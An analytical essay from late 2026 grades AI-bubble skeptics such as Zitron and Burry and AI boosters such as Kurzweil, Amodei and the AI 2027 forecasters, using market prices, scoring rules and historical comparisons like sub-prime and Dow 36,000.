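In August 2025 Zitron listed events that he thought would have to happen before the bubble had fully burst. He declined to set a strict timeline but described the piece as an attempt to write down what could happen in the next 18 months. He also cited a venture capitalist's estimate that investors would run out of money in six quarters. Both periods end in February 2027, so that is a fair deadline for his forecast.

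| Condition | By December 4, 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth slows | Growth sped up at first, from 56% a year to 73% | Open |
| Funding starts to dry up | Anthropic found buyers for its shares in the middle of a sell-off | Open, but looks unlikely |
| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses | Both are operating | Open, but looks unlikely |
| Going public is almost impossible for either | Anthropic did it | Failed |
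| A big technology company stops its AI spending | Microsoft's spending rose by more than half | Open, but looks unlikely |
| CoreWeave dies | Its shares fell 12% on December 4, but it is still trading | Open |
| The Abilene data center never gets going, or OpenAI can't pay for it | The first buildings were running by September 2025 | First half failed, second half open |

None of the seven forecasts has clearly come true. But Zitron said the process could take more than a year and would happen piece by piece, so several could still come true quickly if lenders lost patience.

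Whether the Nvidia condition is met depends on how much growth has to slow. Nvidia's year-over-year revenue growth was 56% in the quarter that ended in July 2025 and 73% in the quarter that ended in January 2026. No company can keep that up for long, and Zitron called a slowdown inevitable. But he also said that the AI story would crumble once growth slowed, so a drop from 73% to 50% shouldn't count. A quarter in which sales fell would be a fair test. Nvidia isn't planning for falling sales, since it has about $272 billion of commitments due by January 2028.

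Zitron hedged the condition about going public by adding that even a successful IPO would expose the companies' "rotten economics". Anthropic's filing did reveal enormous commitments, but investors who read it still paid more than the offer price. Someone who already thinks the business is rotten will see the filing as proof, so only the condition about going public can be graded.

Zitron wanted a big technology company to announce that it was ending its spending spree, at least partly because it had built enough. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026), published on December 1, reports that Microsoft spent about $115 billion on buildings and equipment in the year to June 2026, or roughly $29 billion a quarter, and a little over $45 billion in the next quarter. It also undermines the 2025 article's claim that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together making barely $35 billion a year from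 AI, a figure he doubted was growing. It quotes a Bloomberg figure of about $34 billion for Microsoft alone in the year to June 2026.

CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them. Zitron called it a time bomb and wrote that it had to finish a data center in Denton, Texas, by October 2025, when large loan repayments began. More than a year later, the company is still in business. This forecast is the most likely of the seven to come true suddenly, because a company with that much debt can fail within weeks if its customers stop paying.

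The second half of the Abilene condition concerns whether OpenAI can pay Oracle. Zitron calculated that OpenAI would need more than $4 billion of revenue a month, plus a lot of new investment, to afford its contract. OpenAI's revenue has now reached that figure but has stopped growing for the moment, and the contract will cost $30 billion a year by 2028, or 60% of OpenAI's current revenue. Judging by Oracle's share price, many investors also doubt that OpenAI can pay.

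Zitron listed two more events that deserve less weight. One was that AI start-ups would begin to fail, which is nearly certain because some start-ups always do. The other was that the markets would make big technology companies justify their AI spending. That has arguably come true this autumn, and he deserves credit for it, but the prediction is too vague to count for much.

### How much further prices would have to fall

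Every warning from 2024 and 2025 fails the price-level test on the chip index. The index closed at about 8,400 on November 20, 19% above its level of 7,083 at the end of 2025.

The Nasdaq has not crashed, but the same comparison shows how large a fall each forecaster still needs:

| Warning | Nasdaq that day | Change by December 4, 2026 | Further fall needed | Lowest close since the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
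| Grantham, March 2024 | About 16,000 | +51% | 34% | 15,268 (April 2025) |
| Zitron, September 2024 | About 17,600 | +37% | 27% | 15,268 (April 2025) |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | About 19,300 | +25% | 20% | 15,268 (April 2025) |
| Zitron, August 2025 | About 21,500 | +13% | 11% | 20,795 (March 2026) |
| Bank of England, October 2025 | About 23,000 | +5% | 5% | 20,795 (March 2026) |
| Marcus, end of 2025 | 23,242 | +4% | 4% | 20,795 (March 2026) |

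The last column shows that the Nasdaq fell below its warning-day level at some point after each warning. A scorer who looked only at prices would have counted all six as correct. But the fall of April 2025 followed President Trump's announcement of tariffs, and the low of March 2026 came a month after the war with Iran began. Neither had much to do with the profits of AI companies, and prices recovered from both within months. Anyone who sold on Zitron's first warning and bought back in April 2025 did well because of the tariff sell-off, which wasn't among the reasons he gave.

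Someone who sold in September 2024 and is still waiting to buy back has done badly so far. Treasury bills paying about 4% a year would have returned roughly 9% since then, while the Nasdaq rose 37%. The index would have to fall about another 20%, to 30% below its record, for the seller to break even with someone who held on. A 30% fall is well within the usual range for a sector after a boom, so the seller may still come out ahead.

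### Zitron's yearly score

Zitron has never published a yearly probability, so his score depends on how a reader interprets *The Subprime AI Crisis*. If he thought the collapse was imminent, he might have meant an 80% chance each year. A milder reading is 50% a year. The most generous reading is that he was 80% sure of a collapse within five years, which is equivalent to about 28% a year.

The table uses years that begin in mid-September. The chip index had two quiet years, then crashed in the third. The Nasdaq has also had two quiet years, but the third isn't over, so its scores are provisional.

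| Forecast | Log score on the chip index | Log score on the Nasdaq so far |
|---|---|---|
| Zitron at 80% a year | −3.44 | −3.22 |
| Zitron at 50% a year | −2.08 | −1.39 |
| Zitron at 28% a year | −1.93 | −0.64 |
| Benchmark of 10% a year | −2.51 | −0.21 |
| Benchmark of 25% a year | −1.96 | −0.58 |
| 10%, then 10%, then 30% | −1.41 | −0.21 |

On the chip index, the 80% reading loses to both benchmarks, the 50% reading beats only the lower one, and the 28% reading beats both, though it barely beats the higher one. The Brier score ranks all six in the same order. So even with the crash in chip shares, Zitron's forecast scores well only if he was much less certain than he sounded.

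The last row shows a forecaster with no opinion about AI who looked up the base rate every September. In September 2024 and September 2025, chip shares had not beaten the rest of the market by enough to count as a boom, so the ordinary rate of about 10% applied. By September 2026 they had passed that threshold easily, and the rate was about 30%. This forecaster scores better than Zitron on both indexes, however his statements are interpreted.

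Choosing the chip index also favors Zitron, because a scorer who picks it now knows that it crashed. The score depends just as much on how large a fall counts as a crash. Chip shares dropped by just under 40% between July 2024 and the tariff panic of April 2025. With a 35% threshold, the crash would have come in Zitron's first year, and the 80% reading would have scored −0.22, the best score of all, even though a trade war caused the fall.

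### Burry's bets against Nvidia and Palantir

In November 2025 Burry's fund disclosed that at the end of September it had held put options on a million Nvidia shares and five million shares of the data-analysis software company Palantir. Headlines said he had bet more than $1 billion, because the filing gave the value of the shares the options covered. Burry replied that the Palantir options had cost him $9.2 million. They gave him the right to sell shares, then trading at about $182, for $50 each in 2027.

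Those options are worth something at expiry only if Palantir's stock has fallen by more than about 73%. He could profit sooner by selling them after a smaller fall, since they gain value as a crash becomes more likely. As with his insurance on sub-prime bonds, the bet was cheap, so it doesn't show that he was sure of a collapse.

His choice of Nvidia looks good. The shares closed at $152.55 on November 30, 2026, about 18% below their $187 price at the end of September 2025, while the chip index rose. Outsiders cannot tell whether he made money. He ended his fund's registration in November 2025, so it no longer has to publish its holdings, and he may have sold the options long before the fall.

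Burry gave a cause that people can check. He argued that the big technology companies overstate their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over five or six years, when newer chips make them obsolete in two or three. He estimated the effect at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If he is right, the companies should have to write down a lot of equipment by 2028. He is wrong if chips from 2023 and 2024 still earn good rents by then. The forecast is still open, and Nvidia's troubles this autumn aren't evidence for or against it.

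### Is this like sub-prime?

Zitron's comparison with sub-prime has changed since 2024. *The Subprime AI Crisis* was mostly about prices. AI companies were selling their services below cost, and other businesses were building products on them. He expected those businesses to struggle once they had to pay the full price, like homeowners whose low introductory mortgage rates had ended. His recent articles are about debt, which is closer to what happened in 2007.

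Zitron cites the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, which found that the big technology companies had more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts. About $1 trillion of this is rent on buildings they haven't moved into yet. Most of the rest consists of contracts under which they must pay whether or not they use the service, and guarantees to cover losses on other companies' leases. For comparison, American sub-prime mortgages came to about $1.3 trillion in 2007.

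Zitron then adds $895 billion of commitments by Anthropic and $718 billion by OpenAI, and reaches a total of more than $4.6 trillion. This exaggerates the possible losses. The two AI companies owe much of this money to the same cloud companies that owe the $3 trillion, for use of the same data centers. If Anthropic stopped paying for a building that Google rents, one building would be empty, but Zitron's total would include it twice. Losses would also be smaller than the commitments because most of the buildings and chips would still be worth something. Only about $435 billion of Anthropic's commitments, less than half, cannot be canceled.

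| | Sub-prime in 2007 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pay | Millions of households with weak credit | A few technology companies, with over $1 trillion resting on OpenAI and Anthropic |
| What they need to keep paying | A new loan every two years or so | New investment, or much faster growth in sales |
| Who loses if they stop | Banks and funds that had borrowed up to 30 times their own money | First the shareholders of very profitable companies, then lenders to weaker ones |
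| How fast creditors can leave | Days or weeks | Years, for most leases and contracts |
| What outsiders can see | Very little about who held the bad bonds | Totals for the big companies, but few payment dates |

The second row is the strongest part of the comparison. By Zitron's figures, OpenAI accounted for about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $12.5 billion a quarter, so its payments to Microsoft alone would use 80% of its sales. It can meet its other commitments only if investors keep giving it money or its revenue starts growing quickly again. Sub-prime borrowers depended on refinancing in much the same way. Zitron has made serious errors with company accounts before, but these numbers come mostly from company filings and Bloomberg.

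The comparison with 2007 is weaker when it comes to who would bear the losses. The banks of 2007 could fail after a small loss, while Microsoft could lose all of OpenAI's business and remain highly profitable. Share prices can fall a long way without anyone defaulting, because shareholders have no right to demand their money back. The smaller data center companies are more like the sub-prime lenders, since they rely on borrowed money and have few customers. If CoreWeave or a similar company failed, its lenders would take losses, and outsiders don't know exactly how those loans are spread among banks, insurers and private funds.

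So far the sell-off doesn't look like a banking crisis. In August 2007 lenders refused to renew short-term loans to each other. But on December 4, 2026, home builders' shares rose and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week, which central banks avoid doing in a panic. This autumn's events give some support to skeptics who predicted a sharp fall in AI shares, but almost none yet to those who predicted another 2008. It may be too early to judge the second forecast, because Lehman Brothers failed 13 months after the first funds were frozen in 2007.

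### Zitron's reply

On November 20, a few hours before the chip index closed below the 40% line, Zitron wrote that the bubble "is yet to burst" but was clearly on its way. He didn't claim victory that weekend, which is consistent with his August 2025 definition. Under that definition, the bubble bursts when big technology companies pull out, investment dries up and AI companies wither for lack of funding. Falling share prices might help cause this, but they don't meet the definition by themselves.

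He responds to the charge that being early means being wrong mainly by attacking the boosters. He says they deny there is a bubble while it grows, then announce near the end that it was obviously a bubble but will have winners, without ever saying who will win, how, or when. He calls this cowardice. The criticism is fair to a lot of commentary, and boosters who make no checkable claims shouldn't mock a skeptic for missing a date.

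The same standard counts against him, though. In *AI Bubble 2027* he called the "AI 2027" forecasters cowards for inventing company names. But "AI 2027" gave dates for its forecasts, while he refused in the same article to give a strict timeline. His reply also doesn't address the main complaint about early warnings, that acting on them cost people money. A reader who sold in September 2024 has missed a 37% rise, whatever the boosters were saying at the time.

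His partial answer is that getting rich from a bubble means leaving before it ends, which only luck or inside knowledge makes possible. If so, a warning that is two years early may still be the best an honest outsider can do. This is a good defense of the 28% reading but a poor one of the 80% reading. If OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave are still in business in late February 2027 and the big technology companies are still spending, a scorer should mark *AI Bubble 2027* as wrong on timing, even if every condition on the list comes true later.

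## Boosters under the same tests

In autumn 1999 the journalist James Glassman and the economist Kevin Hassett published *Dow 36,000*. The book predicted that the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies would more than triple from about 10,300, probably within three to five years. The Dow first closed above 36,000 on November 2, 2021, about 17 years after that period ended.

| | Years from 10,300 to 36,000 | Average rise per year |
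|---|---|---|
| Forecast, fast version | 3 | 52% |
| Forecast, slow version | 5 | 28% |
| What happened | 22 | 5.8% |

Long-term US government bonds paid about 6% a year when the book came out, so over those 22 years shares beat bonds only because of dividends. Consumer prices rose by about 65%, so 36,000 in 2021 was worth about 21,800 in 1999 money.

Glassman and Hassett argued that shares are no riskier than government bonds for people who hold them for decades, so investors should stop demanding a higher return on them. A standard formula shows how much that would matter:

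share price = yearly dividend / (return investors demand − yearly dividend growth)

In 1999 the Dow's dividends were about 1.5% of its price, so the gap in brackets was 1.5%. If investors had accepted a return 1.1 percentage points lower, the gap would have shrunk to about 0.4% and prices would have risen to three and a half times their old level. The Dow instead reached 36,000 in 2021 because company profits rose. Investors paid roughly as much for each dollar of those profits as they had in 1999.

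Glassman and Hassett got the size of the Dow's rise right but not the cause, and the rise took 4.4 times as long as the slow version of their forecast. Someone who bought the Dow's shares when their book came out had lost 29% by October 2002 and, before dividends, was still slightly down after five years. A scorer should either reject the defense that they were merely early or give skeptics the same latitude. If Zitron got 4.4 times the 18 months he suggested for the AI bubble to burst, he would have until spring 2032.

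The economist Irving Fisher said in October 1929 that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau", and by July 1932 the Dow had fallen 89% from its 1929 peak. Fisher is not generally described as having been early, even though the Dow passed that peak in 1954.

### Two grades for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's supporters often say that 86% of his predictions have come true. In a 2022 review of well-known futurists, Luu put the figure at 7%.

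The 86% figure counts 127 of 147 predictions as correct, including 12 that were off by a year or two. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the claim, and marked 4 of 59 predictions correct. The two figures don't cover the same predictions. But if all 59 were among the 147, Luu's grades would put the total at no more than 63% even with the other 88 all correct, so the graders would also have to disagree about what counts as correct.

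Luu grades predictions as written, so an event that arrives late counts as a miss. Kurzweil expected robotic legs to let paraplegic people walk by the early 2000s. Luu thinks a prototype may have existed, but people weren't using such legs in any numbers even in 2022. A lenient grader could point to the prototype and mark the prediction correct. Strict grading also lowered the score of a good forecaster, the programmer Steve Yegge. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 for his predictions as written and 7 or 8 out of 9 for getting the direction right.

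Even graders who use the same data can get different results. Volunteers marked more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 as strongly wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). Of all the individual marks, 12% were "true". Luu first averaged the marks for each prediction, and by that method only 3 of 105 predictions (3%) were true.

*Assessing Kurzweil* is kinder, calling him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because his predictions were detailed and being right about even 30% of them is far better than chance. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the record of three science fiction writers "fine" but concedes that the word has no clear numerical benchmark. Luu answers that Kurzweil's hits tended to be safe ones, such as the spread of hearing implants and the absence of a giant economic collapse. That is a strong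 reply, because people listen to Kurzweil for his bold predictions.

One of Kurzweil's boldest forecasts, made in 2001, was that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, 15 years after the forecast, he had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029. He can't easily dismiss this as a detail of timing, because according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says in his own talks that bad timing is a major reason technology businesses fail.

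### Forecasts by company heads

The heads of AI companies make more specific claims than most boosters, and several of their deadlines have passed.

| Forecaster | Date | Wording | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed, and still not true across the board |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | True of programming, but of little else |
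| Marc Benioff, Salesforce | Early 2025 | A "digital labor revolution" | None | Impossible to grade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Came true late, at Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | "AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Roughly true on time, at Anthropic |

Musk's forecast clearly missed. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had tested could finish about half of the programming tasks that take a human expert five hours. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no human who tried had been able to solve, so in some fields his forecast has come true late. But he said "any one human", which includes the best person in every field.

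The claims about agents were mostly too early. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. He concluded that the promised change hadn't happened. But he acknowledged that coding agents were impressive, and Altman had spoken only of the "first" agents. Benioff's claim that the revolution would be worth trillions of dollars has no date or threshold, so it should be treated like a skeptic's undated prediction of a crash.

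Whether Amodei's forecast about code was right depends on whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was badly wrong. In autumn 2025 The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI was writing 20 to 25% of the code that companies put into use.

On a charitable reading, Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025 he said that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" there, but only "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that the company-wide figure was about 50% and predicted that it would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the original forecast. By late January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Fortune (2026) reported. If both accounts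 are right, Amodei's 90% forecast came true between one and five months late, while his bolder forecast of "essentially all" came true on time. He had hedged the bolder forecast with "may", so it earns less credit.

Redwood reads his words as a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. The log score for that miss is ln 0.35, or −1.05, a modest penalty. Redwood was more troubled that he said the forecast had come true before it had, and never clearly corrected himself. It also considers the share of code a poor measure of progress, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. In autumn 2025 it guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive.

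Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that could replace top human experts in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. Anthropic's prediction is still unresolved, but its deadline is near.

OpenAI's revenue forecasts have held up better than most claims about what AI would do. In 2024 the company told investors to expect $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025, and it took in about $13 billion. It now looks likely to miss its target for the last quarter of 2026. Whether its forecasts seem cautious or overconfident therefore depends on which period is scored.

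### Forecasters who were too cautious

Some of the people with the best forecasting credentials expected too little of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. They were either experts on the subject or "superforecasters", who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests. By autumn 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

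| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities together shows that these results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' numbers as under the superforecasters'. That exaggerates the difference, because the four results aren't independent. The same general improvement in language models produced all of them.

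The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group was more accurate than a forecast that simply extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change.

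In December 2024, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted AI's progress over the next year. She was too optimistic about most test scores but far too pessimistic about revenue. She expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to reach a rate of $17 billion a year by December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion. Part of the error may have come from her starting figure of $4.5 billion, which a friend of hers thought should have been $6.4 billion. With the higher figure and the same growth rate, her forecast would have been about $24 billion, or 21% too low instead of 44%.

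Cotra predicts $110 billion for December 2026, with a 60% chance that the figure falls between $60 billion and $300 billion. She published her 2025 misses in the same article, so readers could consider her record when judging the new forecasts.

### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group presented this as one possible future, and later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not their median, the year by which they thought it was 50% likely. Newspapers that reported in early 2026 that the group had delayed its forecast were comparing the old most likely year with a new median.

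Medians are the right figures to compare. Most of the medians in the next table come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Each is the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo or his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
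|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates apply a shift of about 18 months reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much bigger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), giving such AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They also forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given that only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

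The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%. The group published that failure along with the new dates. But its new forecast depends heavily on one rough estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

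Grades of *AI 2027* itself have varied just as widely. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A critic writing on Second Thoughts objected that this average relied on measures such as test scores and data center construction. On the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, the group's own estimate was only 17% of what it had predicted. If METR is right, actual progress on that measure was five months ahead of the scenario by November.

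A good forecaster can revise a date often, but her revisions should go in both directions. If she could tell that the next one would make the date earlier, she should make it earlier now. Kokotajlo's dates pass this test reasonably well. Lifland's moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by a total of 29 years, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly to the evidence. Kurzweil's date for soaring life expectancy kept moving later, which is the opposite problem.

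### Skeptics and boosters compared

Nobody has taken a random sample of both sides' statements, so the share of claims with dates is only a rough impression:

| Forecaster | Are the claims dated? | Size of a notable error | Are the misses public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Mostly | At least 18 years, on life expectancy | He claims 86% success |
| Amodei | The best-known ones | One to five months, on Anthropic's code | He claimed success too soon |
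| AI Futures Project | Yes, with probabilities | Its main forecasts are still open | Yes, with the data |
| Zitron | Less often than before | His crash forecast is still open | He mostly lists his successes |
| Marcus | Yes, in yearly lists | About nine months so far, on the market's peak | He grades himself, generously |
| Brooks | Yes | Up to seven years, on driverless taxis | Yes, every January |

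Whether forecasters publish their misses seems to have little to do with which side they are on. Brooks and the AI Futures Project disagree about almost everything, but both make predictions with dates and revisit them. Luu compares Zitron to Kurzweil because each uses numbers to lend authority to weak reasoning and replaces failed predictions with similar ones.

The column of errors favors boosters because an error in years can be calculated only after the event has happened. Amodei's error of a few months counts, but a promised technology that never arrives has no final error. Averaging only the forecasts that eventually came true would make boosters look only slightly early, even though some were wrong. Skeptics get a similar advantage if the scorer counts only the crashes that happened.

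A single ranking would also depend on the choice of questions. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a booster gave a 90% chance that OpenAI's sales would at least double in 2026 and a 90% chance that chip shares would not crash, while a skeptic gave each outcome 10%. OpenAI's annualized sales rose from about $20 billion to $50 billion, and chip shares crashed. Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.41, so the choice of a third question would decide which one ranks higher.

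Questions also differ in which side they favor, so a forecaster can get a perfect record by choosing carefully. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who made extreme claims. That takes skill, but as Luu says, a forecaster using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. The method would have been little help to someone deciding in 2022 whether to prepare for much better AI.

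### Audiences and ownership

Both sides gain an audience by sounding certain. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says the surest way to build a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". Zalewski thinks the attention then pushes people further, until an opinion becomes a personal brand that they can't risk changing. A skeptic who lives on subscriptions would lose readers by saying that AI had become useful, just as a futurist who sells courses on accelerating progress would lose customers by saying that progress had slowed. But writers can resist this pressure and still find readers. Luu points to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes moderately about AI and probably has more readers among programmers than Zitron does.

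Ownership affects boosters more, because the head of an AI company needs investors to believe in fast progress. It can affect skeptics too, since an investor who has bet against AI stocks gains when other people get scared. Owners also have some control over whether their forecasts come true. Amodei could not make the whole industry write code with AI, but his own staff had good reasons to use Anthropic's product as much as possible, which raised the share of the company's code that it wrote.

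People with a financial interest are often insiders who know more than others, so ignoring all of them would be a mistake. Luu recalls that the importance of mobile phones and deep learning was obvious inside Google years before many outsiders saw it. But inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft and had excellent information, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

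Redwood trusts the specific claims in the technical documents Anthropic publishes with new models, where more people check them, and gives little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks. The same approach works for skeptics. The figures Zitron takes from company filings deserve more attention than his opinion of the people who run the companies.
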